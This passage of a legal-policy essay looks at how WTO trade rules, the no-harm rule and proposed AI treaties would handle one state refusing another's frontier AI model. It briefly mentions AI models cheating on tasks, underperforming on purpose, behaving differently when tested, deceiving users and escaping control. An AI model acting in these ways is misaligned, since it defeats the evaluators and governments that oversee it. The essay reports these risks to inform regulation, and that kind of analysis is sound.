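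GATS also does not require governments to base a restriction on a risk assessment. But the WTO lists undue licensing requirements among the restrictions that new commitments could limit, so governments that expect to license AI models have some reason to be careful about what they commit to.

### The general exceptions

A state that breaks a rule on goods or services can still rely on the general exceptions in Article XX of GATT and Article XIV of GATS. Both cover measures necessary to protect public morals and human life or health, and GATS also covers public order. The burden of proof then shifts to that state, which has to justify its measure.

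In 2001 the Appellate Body upheld France's ban on asbestos under the health exception. Canada had argued that France could have allowed controlled use, but the Appellate Body accepted that France could choose to halt the risk entirely, so it did not have to adopt an alternative that would let the risk continue. The Appellate Body also applied the rule from *EC–Hormones* that a government may rely on a respected minority scientific view. A government that refused an AI model could therefore cite serious scientists who thought the model dangerous, but it would have to show what was dangerous about it.

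A government can prove that a measure is necessary and still lose, as the United States did in the gambling case. The Appellate Body accepted that the American laws were necessary to protect public morals and public order, and it rejected the panel's view that the United States should first have negotiated with Antigua. But the exceptions also forbid arbitrary discrimination in how a measure is applied, and the United States had not shown that its ban applied equally to American companies taking remote bets on horse races. A government would have the same difficulty if it refused a foreign model as dangerous but let a domestic developer sell an equally capable one.

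### The security exception

Governments may prefer to justify a refusal on national security grounds. Article XXI of GATT and Article XIV *bis* of GATS let a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. Both articles limit this to certain circumstances, mainly nuclear materials, military supplies, and war "or other emergency in international relations".

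The United States has long maintained that only the government concerned can judge whether the security exception applies. In 2019, a panel disagreed in a dispute over Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit. It held that a tribunal can decide objectively whether there is an emergency, meaning armed conflict, heightened tension or general instability. If there is one, the government has wide freedom to define its security interests and choose its response, as long as it acts in good faith and the measure plausibly relates to the emergency. Russia won under this test. In 2022, panels rejected the American defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium because they found no such emergency, and the United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no members.

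The security exception would therefore help a state that excluded a rival's AI during a serious international crisis. It would be much less useful to a state that refused a friendly country's model for behaving unsafely in tests, since unsafe software is not in itself an emergency in international relations. A model built for an army might count as a military supply, but a general-purpose model sold to the public probably would not.

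China has already objected to restrictions of that kind, though not in a dispute about AI. Global Times' *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026), a report in Chinese state media, describes a complaint China made in the WTO's services council in June 2026 about a draft revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act. The draft would use "non-technical risks" to identify "countries of cybersecurity concern" and would restrict suppliers classed as high-risk. China called these criteria arbitrary. The EU would struggle to defend a restriction based openly on non-technical factors with test results, so it might have to rely on the security exception.

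### Notifications and complaints about AI rules

The TBT Agreement requires members to notify a draft technical regulation that may significantly affect trade if the draft departs from international standards or if no such standards exist. The European Union notified its draft AI Act in November 2021, listing its aims as consumer protection, health and safety, quality requirements and harmonization. In April 2024 Kenya notified a code of practice for AI applications, the first AI-specific notification from a developing country.

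China raised a specific trade concern about the draft AI Act in March 2022. Azevedo records that China found the definition of an AI system too broad and wanted to remove market inspectors' power to see a system's source code. The European Union replied that its definition drew on an international one and had to be broad enough to cover future technology. It said inspectors needed access to source code to check high-risk systems, and would have to give reasons before seeing it. In late 2022 and 2023 China also questioned the procedures for checking compliance and the size of the penalties.

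Trade rules on source code matter for any AI approval system, because a regulator may need to examine the inside of a model to judge it. The WTO reports that some recent trade agreements prohibit governments from demanding the source code of mass-market software as a condition of import or sale. Of the agreements it counted, 7 per cent have provisions on source code and only 2 per cent have explicit provisions on AI. The North American agreement lets a regulator obtain code for a specific investigation or inspection. That might cover examining one suspicious model, but it is less clear that it would cover a routine demand to every applicant.

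Estimates of the number of complaints vary widely. Azevedo counted about 500 notifications and 51 specific trade concerns on digital products of all kinds by July 2024, but warned that the manual classification might be imprecise. eTrade for all, summarizing the WTO's 2025 report, says that members had raised 80 concerns focused on AI. Since AI concerns are a subset of digital concerns, another year of complaints is unlikely to explain the gap. The larger figure is probably based on a wider definition of AI or includes other committees, so it is weak evidence that governments are fighting over AI safety rules.

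No government appears to have brought a WTO case against another state's AI rules in 2025 or 2026. The nearest trade actions concerned other digital policies. In July 2025 the Trump administration opened an investigation into Brazil under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, partly over digital trade and electronic payments. The next month President Trump threatened tariffs on countries with digital taxes and market rules that the United States considered discriminatory. The WTO reports that Brazil asked for a panel in November 2026 on additional American duties that followed two Section 301 investigations. The 2025 investigation did not target Brazil's AI rules, but the United States could use Section 301 against a country that refused an American AI model.

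Meanwhile, governments have continued to write and revise AI laws. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The US International Trade Administration's notice *South Korea AI Basic Act* advises American companies to check their compliance before launching a product in Korea. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act to simplify its implementation. Sekine argues that measures like the AI Act are hard to evaluate under WTO rules because those rules do not suit AI. That uncertainty may be one reason governments have complained in committees instead of litigating.

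### Trade law has no minimum standard of safety

Now suppose a state is accused of being too lax. It approved a powerful model, and the developer published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), so anyone can download and run it. Criminals in a third country then used the model to shut down hospitals in a neighbouring state.

The neighbouring state would have no claim under the SPS Agreement, even if the agreement covered AI. The agreement limits restrictions on imports and lets each member choose its own level of protection, including a low one. It does not require a state to protect people in other countries. In the hormone dispute, Europe could defend its own ban but could not ask a panel to find that the United States was wrong to approve the hormones. The TBT Agreement and GATS don't set a minimum level of protection either.

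This gap matters less for food, because a state that distrusts a product can usually stop it at the border. Europe kept out the beef and so avoided most of the risk. A state can refuse to license an AI model, but someone abroad can still use the model to attack the state's hospitals.

The nearest thing to a minimum standard in AI law is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, adopted in May 2024, which Azevedo describes as the first binding commitment on AI. It binds only its parties, which must identify and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But it excludes national defence, gives the parties considerable choice over how to deal with private companies, and leaves disputes to negotiation or other agreed means.

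### The rule against harming other states

General international law limits how far a state may let people on its territory harm its neighbours. The classic case concerned a lead and zinc smelter at Trail in British Columbia, a few miles north of the American border. Sulphur dioxide from the smelter drifted down the Columbia valley and damaged crops and timber in Washington State. Canada and the United States agreed in 1935 to send the dispute to arbitration.

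In *Trail Smelter* the tribunal awarded the United States $78,000 for damage between 1932 and 1937. In its final decision, in 1941, it held that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. The complainant had to establish an injury of "serious consequence" by "clear and convincing evidence". The tribunal also set operating rules for the smelter, including emission limits that varied with the weather. A private company owned the smelter, but Canada was responsible for making sure it operated lawfully.

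The rule now extends well beyond fumes, and lawyers call it the no-harm rule. It requires due diligence, meaning that a state must make a proper effort to prevent significant harm but does not have to succeed. For the approved AI model, the government would be judged on its own decisions about whether to test the model, what conditions to impose and whether to enforce them. It would not be responsible for everything the developer does.

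A claim over the hospitals would first have to show that the rule covers this kind of harm, and the modern cases mostly concern the environment. In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission drafted articles on preventing harm from hazardous activities, and limited them to risks of harm through "physical consequences". But the articles count a low probability of disastrous harm as a significant risk, which would help a claimant. They might cover a model that helped somebody release a pathogen or wreck a chemical plant, but they would not cover fraud or election interference.

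For cyberattacks, a complainant could instead cite the *Corfu Channel* judgment of 1949, in which the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. But governments disagree about applying that duty to cyberattacks. The United Kingdom said in 2021 that state practice had not yet established a specific rule of due diligence in cyberspace. A complainant would also have difficulty showing that the approving state's territory had been used if the attackers ran their own copy of the model elsewhere.

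The complainant would then have to prove causation. Scientists could trace the sulphur dioxide from one smelter through one valley, but the harm from an AI model depends on the choices of people who might have used another tool. Suppose criminals shut down 100 hospitals in the year before the model's release and 130 in the year after, and nothing else had changed. The release would account for 30 of the 130 attacks, or about 23 per cent. No single hospital could show that the attack on it was probably one of the 30, let alone prove it by clear and convincing evidence. The government could claim for the 30 extra attacks together, but would have to rule out other explanations, such as a rival model released in the same year.

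The remedy also depends on how a model is released. The tribunal could limit the smelter's emissions because the operator could reduce them. A developer can likewise restrict a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

### The duty to assess the effects on other states

A complainant might avoid much of this difficulty by challenging the approval process. In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*, Argentina sued Uruguay for authorizing two mills on the river that forms their border. In 2010 the ICJ held that an environmental impact assessment "may now be considered a requirement under general international law" where a proposed industrial activity risks significant harm across a border, especially to a shared resource. The state must carry out the assessment before the project begins and monitor the effects afterwards.

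This duty to assess an activity's effects is the closest general international law comes to Article 5.1 of the SPS Agreement, but it applies to the state that permits an activity instead of the state that restricts one. In a 2015 judgment in two cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, the ICJ confirmed that the duty extends beyond industrial projects. It found that Costa Rica had broken the duty by building a road along a border river without assessing its effects, although Nicaragua had not proved significant harm.

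A government that approved a frontier model without assessing its dangers abroad would be open to a similar claim if judges extended the duty from environmental harm to harm caused by software. The claim might still achieve little, because the court largely let each state decide under its own law what an assessment must contain, taking into account the project's nature, size and likely effects. A government could argue that reading the developer's test results was enough to meet the duty. The *Australia–Apples* ruling, by contrast, required a panel to trace an assessor's reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion.

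Argentina won only a finding that Uruguay had broken its duty under a river treaty to inform the joint river commission and negotiate before authorizing the mills. The court treated that finding as a sufficient remedy and let the one operating mill continue. Argentina had not proved that the mill caused harmful pollution, and the court said that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof. Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma dissented, partly because the court had weighed complicated technical evidence without appointing its own experts. They cited the WTO's practice of consulting experts as a better example.

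### Due diligence after the climate opinion

In July 2025 the ICJ gave the UN General Assembly an advisory opinion on states' duties over climate change. It held that the customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm applies to greenhouse gas emissions, and that the standard of due diligence is stringent because the threat is serious. What a state must do depends on the scientific information available, the relevant international standards, and its own capabilities. The court also said a state may have to act before the science is certain.

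The court's treatment of private companies is more directly relevant to AI approvals. It said that a state may commit a wrongful act by failing to regulate emissions properly, and that granting licences to explore for fossil fuels could contribute to such a failure. By the same reasoning, a government could not avoid responsibility for a reckless AI approval just because a company had built the model. A state with leading developers and a well-equipped testing institute would have to do more than a state with neither.

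Under the same opinion, a state can breach its duty of due diligence even if nobody can trace a particular injury to the breach. To obtain compensation, however, the injured state must show a "sufficiently direct and certain" causal link between the breach and its loss. The court thought this standard flexible enough for climate damage, which has many contributors, but did not decide how much any state owed. The neighbouring state with the damaged hospitals might therefore win a declaration that the approval was reckless but receive no money.

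The comparison with climate change also has limits. The court was interpreting climate treaties that nearly every state has joined, and it could rely on decades of assessments by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Scientists disagree much more about how likely the gravest AI harms are and which precautions would prevent them, so a government could more easily argue that its approval was a reasonable judgment at the time. That defence would be much weaker if ministers had ignored warnings from the government's own testers.

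### Who could hear the case

Even a strong claim needs a court with jurisdiction. Governments accept the WTO's dispute system when they join, but the ICJ can hear a case only if both states have consented, which they can do in a treaty or through a general declaration accepting its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its declaration in the 1980s, after Nicaragua had sued it, and China has none. The ICJ could therefore hear a case against either country over an AI approval only if that country agreed or a relevant treaty gave the court jurisdiction.

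*Trail Smelter* and *Pulp Mills* both went ahead because of such consent. Canada had signed an arbitration agreement, and Uruguay was party to a river treaty that sent disputes to the ICJ. No comparable treaty covers the release of AI models.

The UN General Assembly could ask the court for an advisory opinion on AI, as it did on climate change, without the consent of the states that host the leading developers, though the opinion would not bind them. The neighbouring state could also protest, or suspend some of its own obligations towards the approving state as a countermeasure. But a countermeasure would rest on the neighbouring state's own judgment that the approval was unlawful, and if that judgment was wrong, it would itself have broken the law. If the countermeasure was a tariff, the approving state could challenge it at the WTO.

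## How an SPS-type test would decide a dispute over an AI approval

No treaty lets one state challenge another's refusal of a frontier AI model, and none seems close. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, they agreed on AI only to continue a dialogue and discuss how to notify each other of incidents. Tech Policy Press' *Why Free Trade Agreements Are the Best Bet* calls a global AI treaty "improbable, if not impossible" and expects trade agreements to take its place. Such an agreement could include an SPS-type clause for AI, since the North American agreement already has one for food. The dispute below is invented, and this section applies the WTO's rulings on food and plant health to it.

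State A is home to a leading AI developer. A's regulator approves the company's newest model for general release, relying on the company's own tests and a few weeks of testing by A's AI safety institute, a government body that evaluates models. The company then applies to sell access in State B. B refuses because it fears loss of control, meaning that people could no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down the system. In its published reasons, B cites several well-known papers on how advanced AI might escape human control and declares that it accepts no added risk of this kind. A complains under a clause copied from the SPS Agreement, with AI models in place of additives and contaminants.

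### B's level of protection

B may set its tolerance at zero, and A cannot challenge that choice. Whether B must also estimate a probability depends on which definition of risk assessment the drafters copied. The definition for food requires only an evaluation of possible harm, which suits B. But a model that copied itself onto B's computers would enter the country, establish itself and spread, much as a pest does, so A could argue for the stricter definition for pests and diseases. B would then have to evaluate a likelihood with no record of past catastrophes. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, observe that the field lacks reliable methods even for predicting when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities. The right to choose a level of protection helps a cautious state, but an AI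 clause should also state that a possibility of serious harm is enough.

B must also be consistent. If it lets a domestic company sell an equally capable model trained in a similar way, A can argue that the refusal is disguised protection. This rule needs no change to cover AI, and it may work better for AI than for food because only a few companies build frontier models and their products are fairly easy to compare.

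B has more trouble showing that its refusal keeps the danger out. Unlike hormone-treated beef, a model that escaped its developer's control in A could reach B's networks whether or not B had licensed it. B would therefore have to show that using the model on its own territory adds risk. It could argue, for example, that a model with passwords to B's banks, ministries or power grid could do more damage if it misbehaved. That is plausible, but it is a better reason to keep the model out of sensitive systems than to ban it completely, and A could propose that restriction as a milder alternative. The SPS test therefore works against B here even if B is right about the danger. Rewriting the rules on refusals would not help much, because most of the risk comes from what A allows at home.

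### Respected scientists who fear the model

Under the hormone rulings, a government may rely on a minority view from qualified and respected sources. That rule helps B, because more than a few dissenters fear advanced AI. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. A panel would easily find B's sources respectable. It should also consider the Appellate Body's remark that responsible governments act prudently when lives are at stake.

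However, those respondents gave their opinion of future AI in general. A researcher who has never examined the model that A approved is in much the same position as Dr Lucier, who estimated a cancer risk without studying residues in meat.

### General theory and tests of one model

B's collection of papers would probably fail, as the cancer studies did in *EC–Hormones*, because it is not specific enough. Two projects by METR, a research organization that tests AI models, show what a panel would look for. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) announces a plan to assess the near-term risk of loss of control across the whole industry. Like the cancer studies, that assessment would be relevant to the dispute but would not address the product itself. B would need an evaluation of the particular model, like the one of OpenAI's GPT-5 described in METR's *Progress Report June-August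 2025* (2025). Before GPT-5's release, METR used AI to review the model's reasoning and concluded that it was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, though the review also found that it had cheated many times.

This demand is reasonable up to a point, because a model too weak to cause a catastrophe is safe whatever the theory predicts. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. Tests of A's model could therefore settle some questions that B's papers cannot.

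But testing a model tells a regulator less than measuring a hormone residue, because a model, unlike a residue, may behave differently when it is tested. Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes in the wording of a test can change a model's score considerably, and that nobody can anticipate every dangerous situation. They quote the UK's AI institute as saying that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. Righetti's inference from a failed test also no longer holds if the model underperforms on purpose.

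Some general evidence also applies to A's model. Developers train frontier models in broadly similar ways, and Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can say with certainty how a model trained this way would act in situations unlike its training. B could therefore improve its case with a written analysis that shows what the model can do without supervision, describes how similarly trained models have deceived their users, and explains why the available safeguards might not hold. Such an analysis would be enough under the more generous reading of the hormone rulings.

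Under the stricter reading, B would need an experiment in which this model escaped control. A state would have to observe the danger before acting against it, which makes no sense if the harm could be irreversible. The specificity rule needs rewriting so that evidence from similar models counts when the assessor explains why it applies.

### Evidence the developer keeps secret

The developer has most of the information B needs for such an analysis. A could keep that information secret and still win the dispute, as the United States and Canada did over the hormone MGA. Outside evaluators of AI face a similar difficulty even when a company invites them in.

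METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to keep out details "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that material had been redacted. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

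If A had based its approval on a report like this, neither B nor a panel could trace the reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion. But *Australia–Apples* requires a state to show that reasoning only when it restricts a product.

B may not be able to run its own tests either. Scholefield and colleagues point out that safety institutes may get the deepest access only to models built in their own countries, and so would have to recognize each other's results. The SPS Agreement already requires this kind of recognition when an exporter demonstrates that its rules are protective enough, but A can't demonstrate that while it withholds the evidence.

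B could withhold approval until the developer cooperated. This might work if B were as large a market as the European Union, but a developer could choose not to offer the product in a small country. If copied unchanged, the SPS rule harms B, because B has to produce an assessment while A and the developer can withhold the evidence it needs.

### A provisional refusal

B's best defence would be the equivalent of Article 5.7, on provisional measures. B could cite the papers on AI takeover and recorded misbehaviour by similar models as the available information that points to a danger. The parties would mainly dispute whether the evidence is insufficient.

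A would argue that an assessment is possible because its institute had completed one. B would answer that evaluators themselves say their tests cannot establish safety. A could then reply that B's argument would make the evidence insufficient for every frontier model indefinitely. It could cite *Japan–Apples*, where the Appellate Body held that doubts remaining after thorough study do not make evidence insufficient.

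The panel's decision would probably depend on how precisely B described the gaps in the evidence. B would have a stronger case if, instead of saying only that nobody understands AI, it said that nobody had checked whether the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, and that the developer held records that might show whether it does.

B would then have to look for the missing data. Suppose it asks A and the developer for the records and both decline. B would not lose for that reason alone, because Article 5.7 requires a real effort to get the data, not success. But B would have nothing new to consider at each review, and a panel might eventually conclude that B's own refusal was no longer provisional. Some of the missing knowledge also does not exist yet. For instance, a reliable way to read a model's goals from its inner workings would be a scientific discovery, and B cannot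 be expected to make one by a set date.

The rule helps B for the first few months, but it gives the developer a reason to say nothing and wait. The rule should make the side that withholds the data bear the consequences.

### Waiting for better tests

Instead of refusing, B might leave the application pending until researchers had invented better tests. *EC–Biotech* suggests that this would become an undue delay, since B could have refused provisionally or approved the model for a limited time under conditions. The rule against undue delay helps both sides, because A gets a decision with reasons while the model is still worth selling and B can still refuse.

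A missed deadline can also benefit the developer. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticizes a proposed framework under which CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, would have to evaluate a model before release. The centre could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation was not finished in time. The institute notes that this requirement is effective only if the centre has enough staff and tools to keep up. Under the SPS rule, by contrast, a slow regulator may break the treaty, but the product stays off the market until the regulator decides. An AI clause should also keep a model off the market until a decision is made, and should pause the deadline while the developer withholds data.

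### The likely result

B would lose if it defended the refusal as permanent and relied only on the papers. It would have a fair chance if the refusal were provisional and B had identified the missing evidence and asked for it. If A won, B could write a better assessment and refuse the model again.

The panel would not decide in either case whether A should have approved the model. Winning would keep the model out of B's offices, but it would continue to run in A. If B was right about the danger, a loss of control there could threaten both countries.

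### What food safety has and AI lacks

Changing the test would not be enough, because WTO panels also rely on institutions that have no equivalent in AI. For many foods, Codex gives them an outside standard based on the work of independent scientists. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the American think tank CSIS, describes four measures that recur in American and foreign laws on frontier AI as an emerging global baseline. They include a written safety framework, its publication and a risk assessment. Such measures specify which documents a developer must produce but, unlike a Codex residue limit, they don't set how much danger is acceptable.

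The closest thing to a numerical limit is a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The international proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set their lowest thresholds for regulation between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP, and a 2026 proposal by the ICT4Peace Foundation starts at 10²⁶ to 10²⁷. The lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of a million. The thresholds trigger different duties, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks, but no body has the authority to settle it. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) would put the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, while Scher and colleagues would give the final say to the United States and China.

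Independent experts are also scarce. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. The ruling in *US–Continued Suspension* would exclude anyone who had helped assess the model, and presumably the developer's employees too. Employees of its rivals would have an interest in the result. Even outside evaluators depend on the companies. METR's confidence in its GPT-5 results rested partly on OpenAI's answers to a list of questions.

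The speed of AI development makes the length of WTO disputes a much bigger problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it, that a model completes half the time. If the trend continued, horizons would grow over t months by a factor of

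2^(t/3.6)

In the two years *EC–Hormones* took to reach the Appellate Body's report, the length of the tasks AI models can do would grow by a factor of about 100, so a model that could do a day's work at the start of the case would have successors that could do several months' work by the end.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, though the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. If the doubling time were 10 per cent longer, the horizons would still grow about 67-fold. Nobody knows whether the trend will last two years, but the ruling would probably concern a model that was no longer sold.

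The most dangerous model might also never be for sale. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's findings at Anthropic that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration. A company could lose control of a model it used only for AI research. A clause about imports would not apply in that case, because other states would have had no import to refuse.

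Tariffs are a poor remedy for the harm a reckless approval could cause, and would be useless after a catastrophe. If B wrongly refuses the model, arbitrators can estimate A's lost sales and let A retaliate by the same amount. But if A recklessly approves it, B has lost no exports, so the same formula would allow B no retaliation.

### Four proposals for AI treaties

Writers on AI governance have proposed several other ways to handle such disagreements. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an international organization to certify countries whose AI regulation met common standards. They hoped that governments would agree on its structure within six months of a global summit, which did not happen. Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional" treaty that would require governments to pause the development of models that safety institutes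 found too dangerous. The most restrictive proposal, a November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues, would prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The ICT4Peace plan, set out in Stauffacher's *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (2026), is the least restrictive and would limit binding rules to a few extreme risks.

| Proposal | Models covered | Who sets the standard | What happens when states disagree |
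|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Frontier models, for example those above 10²⁴ FLOP | A new organization, working with national regulators | Certified states bar imports that contain AI from uncertified ones |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Models above a threshold that safety institutes choose | A network of safety institutes | The listed provisions include no dispute procedure |
| Scher and colleagues | Training monitored above 10²² FLOP and prohibited above 10²⁴ | A technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes | The accused state replies within 36 hours and explains within 5 days, then a council decides |
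| Stauffacher | Models above 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP with exceptional capabilities | Treaty negotiators, with a UN scientific panel reviewing the threshold | None of the plan's three layers includes a dispute procedure |

Certification would spare B from assessing each model. If A were uncertified, B would automatically refuse its models. If A were certified, B could still apply stricter rules. Trager and colleagues point to aviation, where in 2015, after a Russian airliner crashed, the United Kingdom stopped flights to an Egyptian airport without waiting for the international aviation body to act. They also cite the Financial Action Task Force, which publicly lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. The share of countries meeting its recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022, though they concede that the task force's effect on money laundering is hard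 to measure.

According to the paper, such import bans are compatible with trade law, at least on their face, because trade law has exceptions for safety and security. That seems optimistic, because a ban based on country of origin would also keep out a safe model from an uncertified state, and that state could call the ban arbitrary.

Under the conditional treaty, safety institutes must be "convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk, but the provisions do not cover a case where A's institute is convinced and B's is not. Since governments remain responsible for ordering a pause, A could presumably follow its own institute.

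The superintelligence draft would ban new training above 10²⁴ FLOP, so the dispute would hardly arise. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, already used about four times that much. Inspectors would have to determine how much computing a developer had used, which is much easier than deciding whether a model was dangerous, but the limit would also stop models that were safe.

The draft's deadlines suit AI far better than the WTO's do. At METR's rate, time horizons would grow by only about 3 per cent in five days. But the deadlines cover only the accused state's reply and explanation. The council then decides, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. It would act by consensus, so either could block a finding against itself, as losing governments could under GATT. The draft also authorizes cyberattacks and military strikes against a state trying to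 build superintelligence, and the council reviews these attacks for necessity and proportion. If the council deadlocked, states might use force without any ruling.

Stauffacher's plan leaves rules on deployment to each country, so A could not complain about B's refusal. B could complain about A's approval only if the model was above the threshold and A had broken one of the binding rules. This is almost the reverse of the SPS Agreement. It fits the danger better because the state where a developer works can do the most to prevent a loss of control. But without a way to decide disputes, A could claim to follow the rules while interpreting them as it liked.

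### A clause written for AI

An AI treaty could keep a state's right to choose its level of protection and its duty to explain a refusal. The six provisions below would change the rest.

A state that refuses to approve a model must publish a reasoned account of how the model could cause serious harm, but the state does not have to estimate a probability. It may rely on evidence from similar models if it explains why that evidence applies.

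A protectionist government could write one such account and use it against every foreign model, because frontier models have much in common. Requiring the government to treat its own developers' models the same way would prevent some abuse, but it would not restrain a state that has no developers and wants to protect, say, its translators. That risk is probably acceptable, since the exporter would lose only some sales in one country.

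> A state that approves a model must give any state considering the model the full test results, including unfavourable ones, and secure access so that it can repeat the tests. The approving state must report serious incidents within 72 hours. If it withholds evidence, a tribunal may assume that the evidence supports a refusal.

GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, an article from a security policy centre in Geneva, suggests the 72-hour period and compares it with practice in aviation and nuclear power. The rest of the provision is difficult because test results can reveal how to build a powerful model or misuse one. Trager and colleagues thought that governments with leading developers would refuse to share some information even when sharing it would serve the public. They suggest following the International Atomic Energy Agency, which shows secret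 intelligence only to a few staff bound by confidentiality. A tribunal could let a few such inspectors see the evidence and report only whether it supported the approval. B would have to trust the inspectors, but it would know more about the approval than Europe ever learned about MGA.

> No state may let a developer release a frontier model, or use it internally, until independent testers have examined it for agreed dangers and the developer has shown that people can control it and shut it down.

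This minimum standard would cover the state that approves too much and the model that nobody trades. The trouble is that nobody knows how to show that a model meets it. Scholefield and colleagues mention the American nuclear regulator's target of less than one damaged reactor core in 10,000 years of operation. Suppose a treaty allowed a model at most one serious failure in 10,000 tasks. To be 95 per cent confident of this, testers would need a run of n independent tasks without a failure, where

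n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1/10,000) ≈ 30,000

Running 30,000 tasks might be feasible, but the calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model does not detect that it is being tested. If either assumption fails, the result is weak evidence of safety. Governments would probably end up checking whether developers had followed agreed procedures. Such checks would still catch a government that approved a model without any independent testing, but a dangerous model could pass them.

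> If essential evidence is missing, a state may refuse a model for six months. It may renew the refusal if it names the missing evidence and shows that it has tried to obtain it. After two renewals, it must approve the model or give full reasons for refusing it. Time does not count while the developer or its government withholds the evidence.

A would object that this lets B refuse for 18 months, longer than many models stay on the market, so a provisional refusal would in practice be a ban. A shorter period would reduce the problem, but a small country might then run out of time before finding anyone to examine the data. The last sentence gives the developer a way to speed up the process.

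> A standing panel of experts with no ties to the developer or its competitors decides each dispute within 30 days. The refusal stays in force until the panel decides.

A ruling made within 30 days would still concern a current model, since time horizons would grow by about a fifth in that time at METR's rate. But 30 days is very little time to follow a complicated assessment step by step, and the panel might trust whichever side wrote more clearly. It would have to rule only on whether B had given coherent reasons for a refusal, or whether A had completed the required tests. Panel members would also be hard to find, because governments would have to pay them well enough to turn down offers from AI companies.

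If a state has let a developer release or use a model in breach of the minimum standard, the panel may order the state to suspend that use. If the state does not comply, other states may cut off its supply of advanced chips and computing services as well as trade.

This remedy is meant to prevent harm, so its size would not depend on lost exports. It would work best against a country that imports its chips and worst against the country that designs them. A mistaken order could also make a developer lose its lead over a rival in another country, and no later ruling could restore that lead. The governments with the most advanced developers would therefore have the most to lose from this provision, and the treaty would need their participation most.
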